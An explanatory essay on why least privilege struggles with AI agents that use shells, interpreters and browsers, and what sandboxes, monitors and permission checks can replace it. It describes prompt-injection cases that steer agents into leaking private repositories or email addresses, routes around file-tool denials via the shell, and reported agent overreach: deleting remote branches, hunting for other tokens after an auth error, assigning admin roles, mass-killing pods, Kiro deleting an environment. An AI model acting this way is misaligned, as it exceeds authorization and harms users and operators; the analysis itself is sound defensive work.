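# AI agents that need general-purpose power: where least privilege fails and what can replace it

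## Least privilege and the agents it is applied to

Least privilege is the computer security rule that a program or person should hold only the permissions needed for the job at hand. Security engineers have applied it since the 1970s, mostly to programs that do one predictable thing. It is harder to apply to AI agents, which are AI models that pursue a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. Some tasks, such as finding a bug in a large system or keeping a company's servers running, require tools that can do almost anything. Giving the agent fewer tools may then stop the work without removing the danger. People who deploy such agents therefore add other protections, such as isolated environments, reversible actions, human approval and automated checks.

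The standard statement of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, written when many users often shared one computer. One of its eight design principles was that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that a program's privileges limit the damage its accidents or errors can cause. They added that having fewer privileged programs reduces unintended interactions and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Another principle, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Without those checks, limits on privilege are not enforced. Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat any of the eight principles as absolute, but they saw a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and a reason to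 review the design carefully.

A nightly backup job shows how least privilege works. The program has to read a company's files and copy them to one storage location. An administrator lets it read the files and write to that location, but not delete files, install software or open connections to anywhere else. If a bug makes the program try to delete each file after copying it, the operating system blocks the deletion. An attacker who takes over the program can read the same files and spoil the copies, but can't delete the originals or send them out of the company. Least privilege is easy to apply here because the program does the same thing every night, so the administrator can list every permission in advance, and because each permission allows little more than the job requires.

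### How an agent acts

An agent has no such fixed routine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop in which an agent works. The host, which is ordinary software, gives the model descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured request that specifies a tool and its arguments. The host runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which may then make another request. The loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it. A tool is any operation the host will carry out at the model's request, such as searching a database, reading a file, sending a message or running a command.

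The model produces only text. Its requests take effect because the host or the tools hold credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that a service accepts as proof of who is asking. This separates roles that older software tended to combine. One party asks for the task, the model picks the action, the host holds the credentials, and an outside service carries out the request. The service can check that the token is valid, but usually not whether the user wanted this particular action. Surapani and colleagues connect this gap to the confused deputy problem, an old difficulty in which an intermediary uses its authority for someone who has no right to the result.

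### Permission and authority

A permission is an allowed operation on a resource, such as writing to one code repository (a project's store of code and its history). Authority is broader and covers everything an agent can cause to happen, directly or through the tools and credentials it can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) makes much the same distinction between a permission and what it calls effective authority.

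A user who has no access to a file today may still be able to get it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this with the question of whether a user named O'Hara could get at file X. To answer it, one must check whether O'Hara has access now, whether O'Hara can change the list of people with access, whether O'Hara can change who may change that list, and so on.

A more recent case comes from GitHub, the code-hosting service. Developers there write workflows, which are scripts that GitHub runs automatically when, for example, someone submits new code for testing. Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, found that GitHub decrypted all the secrets named in a workflow and put them in a file that every step could read, even when the developer had passed a secret to only one step. The researchers also built a demonstration plugin that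 used a workflow's permission to write to the repository to add a new workflow. Permission to change files therefore also allowed the plugin to schedule new programs.

In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which agents find and call tools. The user signs in with a classic access token that carries GitHub's broad "repo" scope. This gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 with write access, that work on every repository the user can access. The user then asks for a summary of the open issues (bug reports and requests) in one repository. That takes two read-only tools on that repository, so the token allows more operations than the task needs, and on more repositories.

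Attackers can use that surplus through prompt injection, planting text in material the agent reads to redirect it from the user's task. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported attack in which a malicious instruction in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing their contents. A token that could only read that public repository would have prevented the attack.

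Surplus authority also seems to matter more when an agent holds it than when a person does. Parkinson and colleagues note that it persists among people and ordinary services because they never use most of it. Agents do use it, and Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of the cases where a less powerful one would have sufficed.

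### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which describes an automated permission check for the company's coding agent, distinguishes four possible causes, only one of which is an attacker.

- **Overeagerness.** The agent works toward the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project; the agent listed the branches on the remote server, matched them against a pattern and issued a delete command. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.
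- **Honest mistake.** The agent misjudges how far an action reaches. It treats a shared resource as a test resource, or someone else's branch as its own.
- **Prompt injection.** Planted instructions in a file, a webpage or a tool's output turn the agent toward the attacker's ends.
- **Misaligned goals.** The model pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tested each model for it before release.

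Most of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log were undramatic. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributed both to overeagerness and said such actions are hard to catch because they involve no hostile reasoning. They look like sensible problem-solving that goes beyond what the user authorized.

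Clearer instructions may help with mistakes, filters on incoming text with injection, and better training with overeagerness and misaligned goals. But choosing among these remedies requires knowing which cause to expect, and a deleted database looks the same under all four. Anthropic concludes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action", but the check it describes has to judge each action before blocking it. Under least privilege, the service refuses any request the agent lacks permission for, without having to judge whether the model misread its instructions, followed an attacker's or pursued a goal of its own. This is the main attraction of least privilege for people who cannot inspect a model's motives with confidence.

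Least privilege has limits apart from those that general-purpose tools create. Any of the four causes can still lead an agent to misuse a permission it needs. For example, an agent that may write to a repository may write something harmful there. Refusing a permission also prevents an action only if the agent has no other way to take it. In another of Anthropic's examples, an agent ran into an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching configuration files and environment variables for other tokens. The original refusal still held, but the agent's authority was wider than its permissions because it could use any working token it found. An agent acting on a plain mistake would seldom find such a route, but an overeager, hijacked or misaligned one may look for it, so the same permissions protect less well against those three causes.

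### Why agents hold too much authority

Some excess authority comes from carelessness. To show how rarely organisations achieve least privilege, Parkinson and colleagues cite findings that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows were over-privileged and that identities in one vendor's analysis of cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. Both figures concern ordinary software and its users, but agents work through the same tokens and accounts, so the same carelessness affects them.

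The 99.8% figure for GitHub comes from Koishybayev and colleagues, and it is the share of workflows that kept the default permissions. Workflows at the time received write access to the repository by default. Developers could restrict this with a line in the workflow file, but only 900 of the 447,000 workflows had one. The researchers argue that automated testing and release rarely need to change a project's code, which is reasonable, but they did not check whether each workflow needed write access. Their sample probably leans toward workflows with some need for it, since they picked repositories in which GitHub's automation account had left recorded activity. GitHub had also introduced the finer controls only in 2021, and the activity records ran to July of that year. The figure is good evidence that developers tend to keep a default, but it does not measure how many workflows had more access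 than they needed.

In February 2023, GitHub made the token read-only by default for new organisations and repositories but left existing ones unchanged (GitHub, 2023). That June, it released a tool that monitors a workflow and recommends the minimum permissions it needs (GitHub, 2023). In *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Huang and Lin compared two versions of the same 18,938 workflows. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% in December 2022 to 74.9% in September 2024. That is slow progress, although specifying no permissions is less risky where the default is read-only.

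The 1% figure comes from Microsoft's 2023 report on cloud permissions, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Just 1% of Cloud Permissions Are Actively Used*. Microsoft's own announcement, *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks report now published* (Simons, 2023), said that "workload identities" (apps, scripts, virtual machines and the like) used under 5% of their granted permissions, and that administrator accounts with access to everything used under 2%. About 80% of the workload identities were inactive, so a good part of the gap comes from accounts that should have been closed. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* (2024) put the share in use at 2% of 51,000 granted permissions and rated half of the 51,000 high-risk. Microsoft sells a product that finds and removes unused permissions, so it has an interest in reporting large gaps. But even if the true shares were several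 times higher, most granted permissions would still be unused.

Better defaults, closed accounts, and audits that compare what an identity holds with what it uses can correct carelessness. Audits work less well when nobody can know in advance which permissions will be needed. An engineer who restores a database once in two years holds a permission that looks unused on almost any day. The GitHub assistant has the same problem on a shorter timescale. Its read-only token is enough for the issue summary, but the user's next request is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. The requirements can change even within one task, because the agent may discover only halfway through where the fault lies. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that any single set of permissions large enough for all of an agent's tasks will often exceed what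 a particular task requires.

The owner can grant permissions when a need appears and withdraw them afterwards, and Parkinson and colleagues propose leasing them to the agent for a limited time at a price. These measures are only a partial solution, because someone or something must still decide whether each new request is justified, and the request may come from an agent that has just read an attacker's instructions.

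Better defaults and better timing both assume that the permission the job needs is different from the permission that could do the harm. With a general-purpose tool, such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a code interpreter or a browser, the two permissions are the same, because the tool's effects depend on the program or instructions passed to it. To fix the failing build, the agent has to change code and run the project's tests. The tests are programs the agent can edit, so permission to run them is in effect permission to run whatever the agent writes, and no checker can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do. An audit of unused permissions would find nothing to remove, since the agent uses the shell all day for legitimate work. For some tasks, every set of tools sufficient for the task also allows serious harm outside it. These tasks are inherently general,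 and neither a more careful administrator nor a better-timed grant removes the excess permission.

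## Why a tool that runs programs resists narrow permissions

The effects an agent can produce with its tools are a better guide to the damage it can do than the number of tools it has. These effects include reading or changing particular files, contacting particular machines, and deleting particular records. E(T) denotes the set of effects available through a collection of tools T. It depends on the account and credentials behind the tools as well as on the tools themselves, so it describes the agent's authority and not just its permissions. Removing a tool makes the agent safer only if E(T) shrinks.

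Suppose an agent on a developer's laptop has four tools, all running under the developer's account. Three of them read, write and edit files, and the fourth is a shell. The shell can start any program on the laptop, including programs that display a file, create one or change a line in one. Every effect of the file tools is therefore already an effect of the shell, and

E({read, write, edit, shell}) = E({shell}).

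If an administrator removes the three file tools and leaves only the shell, the agent loses no authority, because the shell can do everything those tools could. Blocking the file tools from opening a folder of passwords doesn't reduce its authority either if the shell can still open the folder.

Anthropic describes this gap in the documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. A rule that denies access to a file covers the built-in file tools and the common file commands that Claude Code recognises, but not a Python or Node script that opens the file itself. Similarly, an agent whose web tool is restricted can still reach the network if it may use Bash, a widely used shell. The University of Vermont likewise warns its Claude Code users that the built-in tools and the shell can reach the same files, and that a control on one does not automatically cover the other.

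Replacing the shell with a tool that looks more specialised does not make an agent safer if that tool also runs programs. *Help! My coding agent can run code*, a 2026 post in the Tidy design newsletter, gives the example of a tool that runs code in R, a language for statistics. R and the shell can each call the other, so the two tools are the same for safety purposes.

Denying the built-in file tools has some limited use, because an agent will often try them first and a refusal may stop a mistake.

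### Editing files and running tests

Fixing the failing build took two permissions, to edit the project's files and to run its tests. Even without a shell, they allow more together than either does alone. Separately, each looks narrow. Edits only change text in one folder, and version control keeps the old text. The tests only run code that the developers wrote. With both permissions, though, the position is different:

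1. The test command runs files in the project folder.
2. The agent can edit those files.
3. The agent therefore chooses what the test command runs.
4. Whatever runs has the developer's account behind it, including the files, network access and stored credentials that the account can use.

So E({edit, test}) contains everything a program could do from that account, which is what the shell allowed. Making the test files read-only doesn't help, because tests call the project's own code, which the agent is there to change.

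An approved command can cause harm that nobody intended. For example, if tests fail because of rows left over in a database, the agent might add a setup step that empties the tables before each run. If the laptop is configured to use a shared database instead of a local copy, the approved test command will then delete other people's data.

In Claude Code's automatic mode, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside the project without any check because people can review the edits through version control. But Anthropic classifies rules that let the agent run any script through a package manager, or any program through an interpreter, as "known to grant arbitrary code execution".

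In Claude Code's manual mode, a developer can choose not to be asked again before the agent runs `npm test`, the usual test command in JavaScript projects. Claude Code then saves the rule for future sessions in that repository. According to Anthropic, it offers such an option only when the prompt can show everything the option would allow. The prompt can show which commands the rule covers, but not all their effects, since the agent may later rewrite the tests.

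### Rules on command names

Many permission systems match the text of a command, and the first words are the easiest part to match but a weak sign of danger. `git push` normally uploads new work to a shared repository. With the force option, it replaces the repository's history and can erase what colleagues have added. GitHub's command-line tool lists issues or deletes them depending on one word. *Help! My coding agent can run code* explains that the designers of command-line tools did not sort safe and dangerous operations by their opening words.

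A rule can cover a command's arguments as well as the program's name. Claude Code, for example, normally treats `find`, which searches for files, as harmless, but a general rule allowing it does not cover the option that deletes whatever it finds. Someone has to work out such exceptions for each program. Anthropic calls rules that try to constrain a command's arguments "fragile", because there are many ways to write the same request. It also says that a rule denying a command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

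Even a rule that parses a command's arguments perfectly can miss what makes the action harmful. A forced push to a branch that only the agent uses is routine, but the same push to a shared branch may destroy a week of somebody's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary pushes, which can be routine or a leak depending on whether the code goes to a team's private repository or a public one. Because the command may be the same in both cases, a rule would need facts about the repository and its users to tell them apart.

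Most users who write rules do not make them this narrow. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. It says 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python or Node that were "essentially equivalent in practice". The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

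If the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a shell rule wrote one that lets the agent run any code. If they are shares of users who wrote shell rules, about half did. Anthropic had a reason to stress these figures, since it published them to promote an automated check that sets the broadest rules aside. But they come from users' settings, not from a survey.

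The figures do not show why people write such rules. Convenience is part of the reason, but a project written in Python also has to run Python, and a rule based on the word "python" cannot separate the scripts the developer wants to run from those the developer would refuse.

### What a check can establish in advance

When the command gives too little information, a system can inspect each script before it runs and allow only the harmless ones, but Rice's theorem limits how well this can work. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, such as "never deletes the customer database". The only exceptions are properties that every program has or that no program has.

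The proof relies on Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Given any program M, one can build a new program that first simulates M, without letting it act on anything, and then deletes the database if the simulation ends. The new program is harmless exactly when M runs forever. A perfect checker for the database rule could therefore determine whether any program M stops, so no such checker can exist.

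Rice's theorem is about the results that programs return, but a script can wipe a disk without returning anything. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) covers such scripts by restating the theorem for the sequence of actions a program performs. The same proof works because the program it constructs performs no action while it waits for the simulation to end.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these ideas to an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether to run them. The gatekeeper must base every verdict on evidence that a machine can check in finite time. If a program breaks a simple prohibition, running it for long enough will prove that it does, but no system of evidence can clear every program that obeys. Confidentiality requires a program's output to be the same whichever secret it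 receives, and neither obedience nor violation of this rule is always provable.

One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that searches the even numbers for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. Test runs of up to a million steps all look harmless, but certifying the program as safe would require proving the conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

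Real programs run on finite machines for limited times, and Pérez-Acle shows that a time limit makes every such rule decidable. However, a checker that is always right must then run for nearly the whole time limit on some programs, so in the worst case it saves almost no time over running them.

Hard cases may be rare, which is a better reason for optimism. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical". Random programs are a poor stand-in for what coding agents write, but the finding fits the proofs, which rely on deliberately constructed awkward programs. An overeager or mistaken agent has no reason to write such programs, and a careful reader may well spot the danger in its script. But a hijacked or misaligned agent may deliberately write code that is hard to judge.

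Checking a script before it runs can fail even when the code is plain, because the script's effects often depend on things outside its text, such as which database a configuration file specifies or what a website returns that day.

### What a monitor can stop

A monitor that works while the program runs can protect a database by refusing a delete request when it comes, without having to predict so far ahead. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which policies can be enforced by mechanisms that follow a program's steps and terminate the program when its next step would break the policy. These mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, a technical term for policies whose every violation becomes definite after a finite number of steps in a single run.

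Access control meets this condition because the violation is the attempt at a forbidden operation. So does a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states to enforce that rule. It permits everything until the program first reads a file, and everything except sending after that.

Information flow policies do not meet Schneider's condition, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that nobody waits forever for a resource, because no finite wait proves that the resource will never arrive. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider later corrected the original result in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), showing that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because no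 monitor can enforce some of the policies that meet it.

Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why enforcement can fail. A mechanism may lack the computing power to reach the right decision, in which case a better one might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter, in which case no mechanism in the same position can succeed. A rule on shell commands fails mainly for the second reason, because it receives the command that starts the tests but no information about the files and connections the tests then open. Schneider warned of the same difficulty in his example, where the rule works only if the monitor covers every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels of the target".

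*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends Schneider's analysis to gates that allow or block an agent's tool calls. A gate can enforce a daily limit on transfers to each recipient, because every call to the payment tool includes the amount and the recipient, and the gate can keep a running total. A rule against emailing personal information to unapproved recipients is harder to enforce, because a person or program must judge whether each message contains personal information and will make errors.

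A gate that relies on a fallible judge must trade off its miss rate (the share of dangerous actions it lets through) against its false-block rate (the share of legitimate actions it stops). Ray shows that this tradeoff has a limit that no rule using the same information can beat. A shell command gives a judge far less information than a payment call does, so a gate on shell commands will usually make more errors of one kind or the other.

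### What the theory leaves open

These results don't rule out a check that also blocks some harmless programs. Rice's theorem excludes a checker that correctly classifies every program, but a cautious checker can refuse any program it cannot show to be harmless. In Pérez-Acle's formulation, there are programs the gatekeeper must admit. It needs a checkable set that contains all of them and none of the forbidden ones, and it may admit or refuse the rest. Schneider describes one established method, proof-carrying code, in which a program arrives with a proof that it obeys the policy and the host checks the proof before running the program.

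Caution blocks some legitimate work. Schneider notes that a policy stricter than the intended one still enforces the intended one, and that the extreme case is a policy that permits nothing. A cautious policy would probably block much of a coding agent's work, because few ordinary test suites come with any proof of how they will behave.

The theory also allows limits on files and networks. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a connection, and the operating system can block the request without any information about the program's purpose. Anthropic offers a sandbox for Claude Code that works this way and covers every program the agent's commands start. Such limits can reliably keep a program from contacting an unapproved server, but they do not distinguish a routine upload to an approved server from a leak to the same server.

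### Clicks and keystrokes

Narrow permissions are also hard to write for an agent that operates a web browser. It acts by clicking, typing and scrolling, and these actions mean almost nothing on their own. A click may open an email or delete it, depending on where it lands. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this the semantic gap. A user might want to let the agent buy something on Amazon only if the total is under 50 dollars. A rule that permits clicks only at one pair of screen coordinates can't express that, because the same spot can do different things on different pages.

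Blocking individual tools does not work well either. Meng and colleagues studied a real attack that planted instructions in a GitHub issue for OpenAI's browser agent to collect the user's private email address from another site, Hacker News. When they blocked a different browser agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, it reached the site through a search engine. The navigation and click tools have overlapping effects, as the file tools and the shell do, so removing one still leaves the agent a way to reach the site.

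Meng and colleagues propose applying the rule to requests sent over HTTP, the protocol browsers use, because these requests identify the action being taken. Whatever the agent clicks, a purchase or a deletion reaches the website as an HTTP request. For example, a request to add a login key to GitLab, a code-hosting service, can be recognised as such. Their browser extension checks these requests against a policy. In their tests, its policies blocked the injection attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web agents, and added 7.25% to 15% to response times.

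The extension has to know what each request means, so the researchers rely on website developers to publish a map of their site's requests. They compare it to the files that sites already publish for search engines. The comparison is fair, but the method still depends on sites that have no map today. It also assumes that the agent stays inside the web page and cannot open local files or developer tools. Under those conditions, a browser becomes something like a set of narrow tools, because a website accepts a limited range of requests and its developers know what they are for, but no comparable map exists for an arbitrary program.

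### A model as all possible programs

Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) trace the difficulty to the model itself in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. An Android developer writes an app for a fixed purpose and selects the permissions it needs, and a reviewer can compare those permissions with the code. With an agent, there is no app to review. The model, in their words, "represents all possible programs at once", and the only specification is a sentence from a user who may know nothing about security.

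In their example, a user asks a browser agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right policy would let the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box, but nobody could have written that policy before the request arrived.

This explains well why permissions for agents are hard to write in advance, but it does not show that every agent has unlimited authority. A model that could in principle carry out any program can still only read issue 745 if that is all its one tool allows. The model's generality becomes authority when a tool lets the model use it, as a shell does by running whatever the model writes. Christodorescu and colleagues still regard least privilege as a necessary part of any defence.

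### A short list of build and test commands

Many developers would say that a coding agent does not need a shell. It mostly edits files, builds the project, runs tests, formats code and saves the result. A dozen exact commands might cover these tasks, and the agent host could refuse everything else.

A list of permitted build and test commands would have stopped several of the incidents in Anthropic's log at the first attempt, including the deletion of remote branches, because no sensible list would contain the commands involved.

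A list of allowed commands still does little to limit an agent's authority if it includes build and test commands, because these run code that the agent can edit. It is better to sort the commands by whether they will run anything the agent has written. A formatter, which only changes how code is laid out, normally does not, and Anthropic keeps rules for formatters in force where it drops those for interpreters. An agent limited to editing and formatting has little authority, but it can't test whether its repairs work. That may be acceptable for correcting documentation, but it would be a severe handicap in tracking down a bug.

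Another option is to replace the shell with many special-purpose tools. *Help! My coding agent can run code* gives two reasons why this tends to disappoint. Agents seem to do better with a few tools that run code than with many narrow ones, although the post bases this on experience, not measurement. And a coding agent is most useful when it can do what its user thinks of, including things the tool's designer did not foresee. According to the post, a fixed set of tools is acceptable for an agent that answers customers' questions, where the range of work is known.

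The objection therefore holds only if everything the test command starts runs where there is nothing valuable to damage or steal. In that case, that environment provides most of the safety, and the short list mainly prevents mistakes.

### A test for inherently general tasks

We can also use the argument about effects to decide whether trimming an agent's tools is worthwhile. A task is inherently general if every set of tools that can produce the effects it needs can also cause some serious harm outside the task.

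In practice, the person who sets up the agent can apply the test in four steps, keeping the machine, accounts and credentials fixed throughout:

1. Write down the harms as concrete events, such as "deletes the customer database" or "publishes the private repository". A vague fear of misuse can't be checked against a list of tools.
2. Find the smallest set of tools that could finish the job, including tools that someone would have to build. An operation that restarts one named service may be able to replace a shell.
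3. Work out what those tools can do together. The main question is whether the agent can write anything that another permitted tool will run. It is also worth asking whether the agent can reach other credentials or change its own permissions.
4. If a listed harm is still possible, remove or narrow the tool that allows it and see whether the agent can still finish. If every change that prevents the harm also prevents the job, treat the task as inherently general.

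Summarising the open issues in one GitHub repository needs only two read-only tools, so it is not inherently general. Repairing a failing build on a laptop that holds the password to a production database probably is inherently general, because the agent has to run code it has edited, and that code can use the password. On a machine without the password, the repair would need the same tools, but they could not reach the database. The test therefore keeps the machine and the accounts fixed, to show whether a shorter list of tools could be enough. If not, the owner can change the surroundings instead.

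Calling a job "inherently general" is a provisional judgment, because nobody can examine every possible set of tools. In practice, it means that people who know the job have looked for a narrower set and failed to find one. A database restore that requires a shell this year may need only a single well-designed command next year.

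## What debugging, infrastructure work and research require

Debugging, running infrastructure and open-ended research are the jobs most likely to inherently require general-purpose power, though for different reasons. An engineer looking for a bug doesn't know where the cause is. An engineer who runs infrastructure may know exactly what to do, but the work consists of operations that can do serious damage. A researcher decides what to read or try next based on what they have just found.

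### Debugging

To fix a bug, an agent has to examine the failing system, guess at a cause, run something to test the guess, and change the code or settings. The examination is the hardest part to plan permissions for. Many companies build their software from dozens of services that call one another, and *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) explains that a single failure can spread through several of them. The service that raises the alarm may be working correctly. To trace the failure to its source, engineers compare logs, performance measurements and records of individual requests from many services, and they often learn which services matter only as they go.

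*TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) measured how poorly a task description predicts the tools an agent will need. The paper simulated a software company in which agents could choose from more than 18,000 tools, and for each of 175 tasks it marked a small set of tools that would be enough. A search based on the task description alone returned only 16.2% of those tools in its top 20 results. A GPT-4.1 agent that could search again at every step found 44.9%.

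An administrator who knows the systems would do better than a text search. But these were mostly ordinary office and programming tasks, and it is probably even harder to tell from a debugging request which tools the agent will need. For example, an agent asked to "fix the app" may need a tool that lists "managed identities" (the accounts that cloud programs use to sign in to other services), though nothing in the request suggests it.

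An agent that can't read enough of a system may guess at the cause of a failure. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Lyu, 2026) tested eleven models on 754 recorded failures of 57 types from two cloud applications. GPT-5 named the right cause without collecting the evidence to confirm it in 33.1% of the cases on one application and 29.4% on the other. The evidence was available, so these figures reflect the model's habits, not a lack of permissions. Tighter limits on reading would presumably make such guesses more common. A wrong guess about a recorded failure does no harm, but in a live system it can lead the agent to try to fix something that isn't broken.

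### A payment job that fails only in production

Suppose a company runs a program at 2 a.m. every night to charge each customer whose subscription renews that day. For the past week, the program has stopped partway through with a timeout error, though it always finishes in the test environment. An engineer asks an agent to find the cause, fix it and make sure the missed payments go through.

The log shows that the payment job was waiting for the database's customer table. The production and test settings match, apart from the passwords and addresses. The database's records show that another program had locked the table, which temporarily prevents other programs from changing it. That program produces a revenue report for the finance team, which moved it from four o'clock to two o'clock a week ago. The test environment doesn't have this report, so the job never fails there. The agent reproduces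 the failure by running both programs on a copy of the data. It then changes the payment job to wait and try again, releases the new version, and charges the customers whom the failed runs missed.

| Step | Access the agent needs | Harm the same access allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read the code and last night's log | The repository and production logs | Copying customer details or keys that have ended up in the logs |
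| Compare production and test settings | Production configuration, including passwords | Using those passwords for anything they permit |
| Find what the job was waiting for | Queries on the live database | Reading every customer's record, or slowing the live site with a heavy query |
| Find what had locked the table | Other teams' schedules and running programs | Reading systems that have nothing to do with payments |
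| Reproduce the failure | Running edited code on a copy of production data | Running any other program, or sending the copy elsewhere |
| Repair and release the job | Permission to change what runs in production | Running any code with the job's credentials |
| Charge the missed customers | The live key for the payment provider | Charging people twice, or charging the wrong amount |

The engineer could not have written this list the evening before. The same timeout could have come from an expired certificate, a full disk, a limit at the payment provider or one customer's malformed record, and each cause would have led the agent to different systems. To cover every plausible cause, the engineer would have had to list nearly every system around the job. A list based on only the most likely causes would probably have left out the finance team's schedule.

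The example also shows how an agent can go too far without bad intent. The quickest repair is to stop the finance report or move it back to four o'clock. An agent with administrator access to the database can do that, but the engineer asked for a repair to the payment job, and the report belongs to someone else. Changing the report would be an out-of-scope action, one that the agent's tools permit but the user did not authorize. Rerunning the whole job is just as tempting, but it could charge some customers twice because each failed run had already charged part of the list.

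Some of this access is easy to remove. The first four steps only involve reading, so a read-only account would be enough for them, and a person could make the missed charges. The release is harder to restrict because any code the agent puts into production runs with the payment key. An agent that releases the repair can therefore charge customers even if nobody gives it the key directly. With the company's accounts as they are, the complete job cannot be done without general-purpose access.

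### Infrastructure

Dangerous operations make up most of infrastructure work, whereas in the payment example they come near the end. The job is to create, resize, reconfigure and delete servers, databases and networks, and even replacing an old server includes deleting it. A more specific tool does not help much, since a tool that only deletes virtual machines (simulated computers that a cloud provider rents out) can still delete the wrong one. GPT-5 made this mistake when Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, with tools that each performed a single operation.

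The resources an agent will need are also hard to predict, because some do not exist until the agent creates them and others depend on which service fails. Google Cloud's *AI in SRE* explains that agents managing live systems need what human engineers have, including an understanding of the whole system and of past incidents. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) works through a simulated outage in which one agent assists with every stage, from the first alert through investigation and mitigation to the written review, with a person in the loop.

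Infrastructure work also tends to involve granting permissions. Cloud platforms grant access through roles, which are named bundles of permissions that an administrator assigns to a person or a program. To create a virtual machine on Azure, an agent has to specify the machine's disk, network, operating system and role assignments. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues point out that managing a storage account also involves assigning roles, although a request to back up the account would be unlikely to mention that. An agent that can assign roles can give a more powerful one to itself or to a program it controls, unless the platform limits which roles it can assign. O'Hara, in Saltzer and Schroeder's example, could gain access to a file in the same way.

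An agent can try to grant too much access without wanting more power. Anthropic describes a case from its own use of Claude Code in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control over the whole cloud account, and the company's automated permission check blocked it because the role exceeded the request. Removing Claude's permission to assign roles would also have prevented this, but then Claude could not have set up the billing access.

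In another of Anthropic's cases, during a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods, which are small groups of programs that a computing cluster starts and stops together. It had also queued deletions that would have taken down hundreds of graphics processors in the middle of training jobs. The check flagged the commands before they ran. Killing a stuck process is routine maintenance, but running the same command across two thousand pods that other people are using would be disastrous.

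Anthropic published both cases as examples of its permission check working, and described each in only a sentence or two. The cases show that a current agent can make such mistakes on ordinary requests, but not how often it does.

### The Kiro outage at Amazon

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers used was interrupted for 13 hours. An AWS spokesperson confirmed to Reuters that an outage occurred in December, but said it affected only a single service for managing costs.

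In its own published account, Amazon blames "user error", specifically a misconfigured role. It says the interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 geographic regions, and led to no customer inquiries. Amazon argues the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that by default Kiro requests authorization before it acts. The spokesperson called it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon also denied the newspaper's report of a second incident that affected AWS.

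These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the newspaper's sources describe what the agent chose to do and Amazon explains why it was able to. Amazon's statement neither confirms nor denies that Kiro deleted the environment. A person with the same role could have deleted it, but agents are more likely than people to use surplus permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues noted.

If Amazon is right about the role, the outage resulted from excess permissions, which least privilege can correct, and is weak evidence that infrastructure work requires dangerous ones. But a narrower role would not have helped an engineer whose job was to rebuild that environment, because deleting and recreating it may be the right repair. Amazon later added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production, which suggests that some of its engineers still need that access.

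### Research

A research agent has to follow leads. It might read a paper that uses a dataset, follow a link from the dataset's page to a code repository, and find a complaint there showing that half the measurements are wrong. The person who asked the question could not have listed these sites in advance, because finding them was part of the task. A list of approved sites works for a literature search in a few known databases, but for an open question it blocks the agent from any useful site that nobody thought to include.

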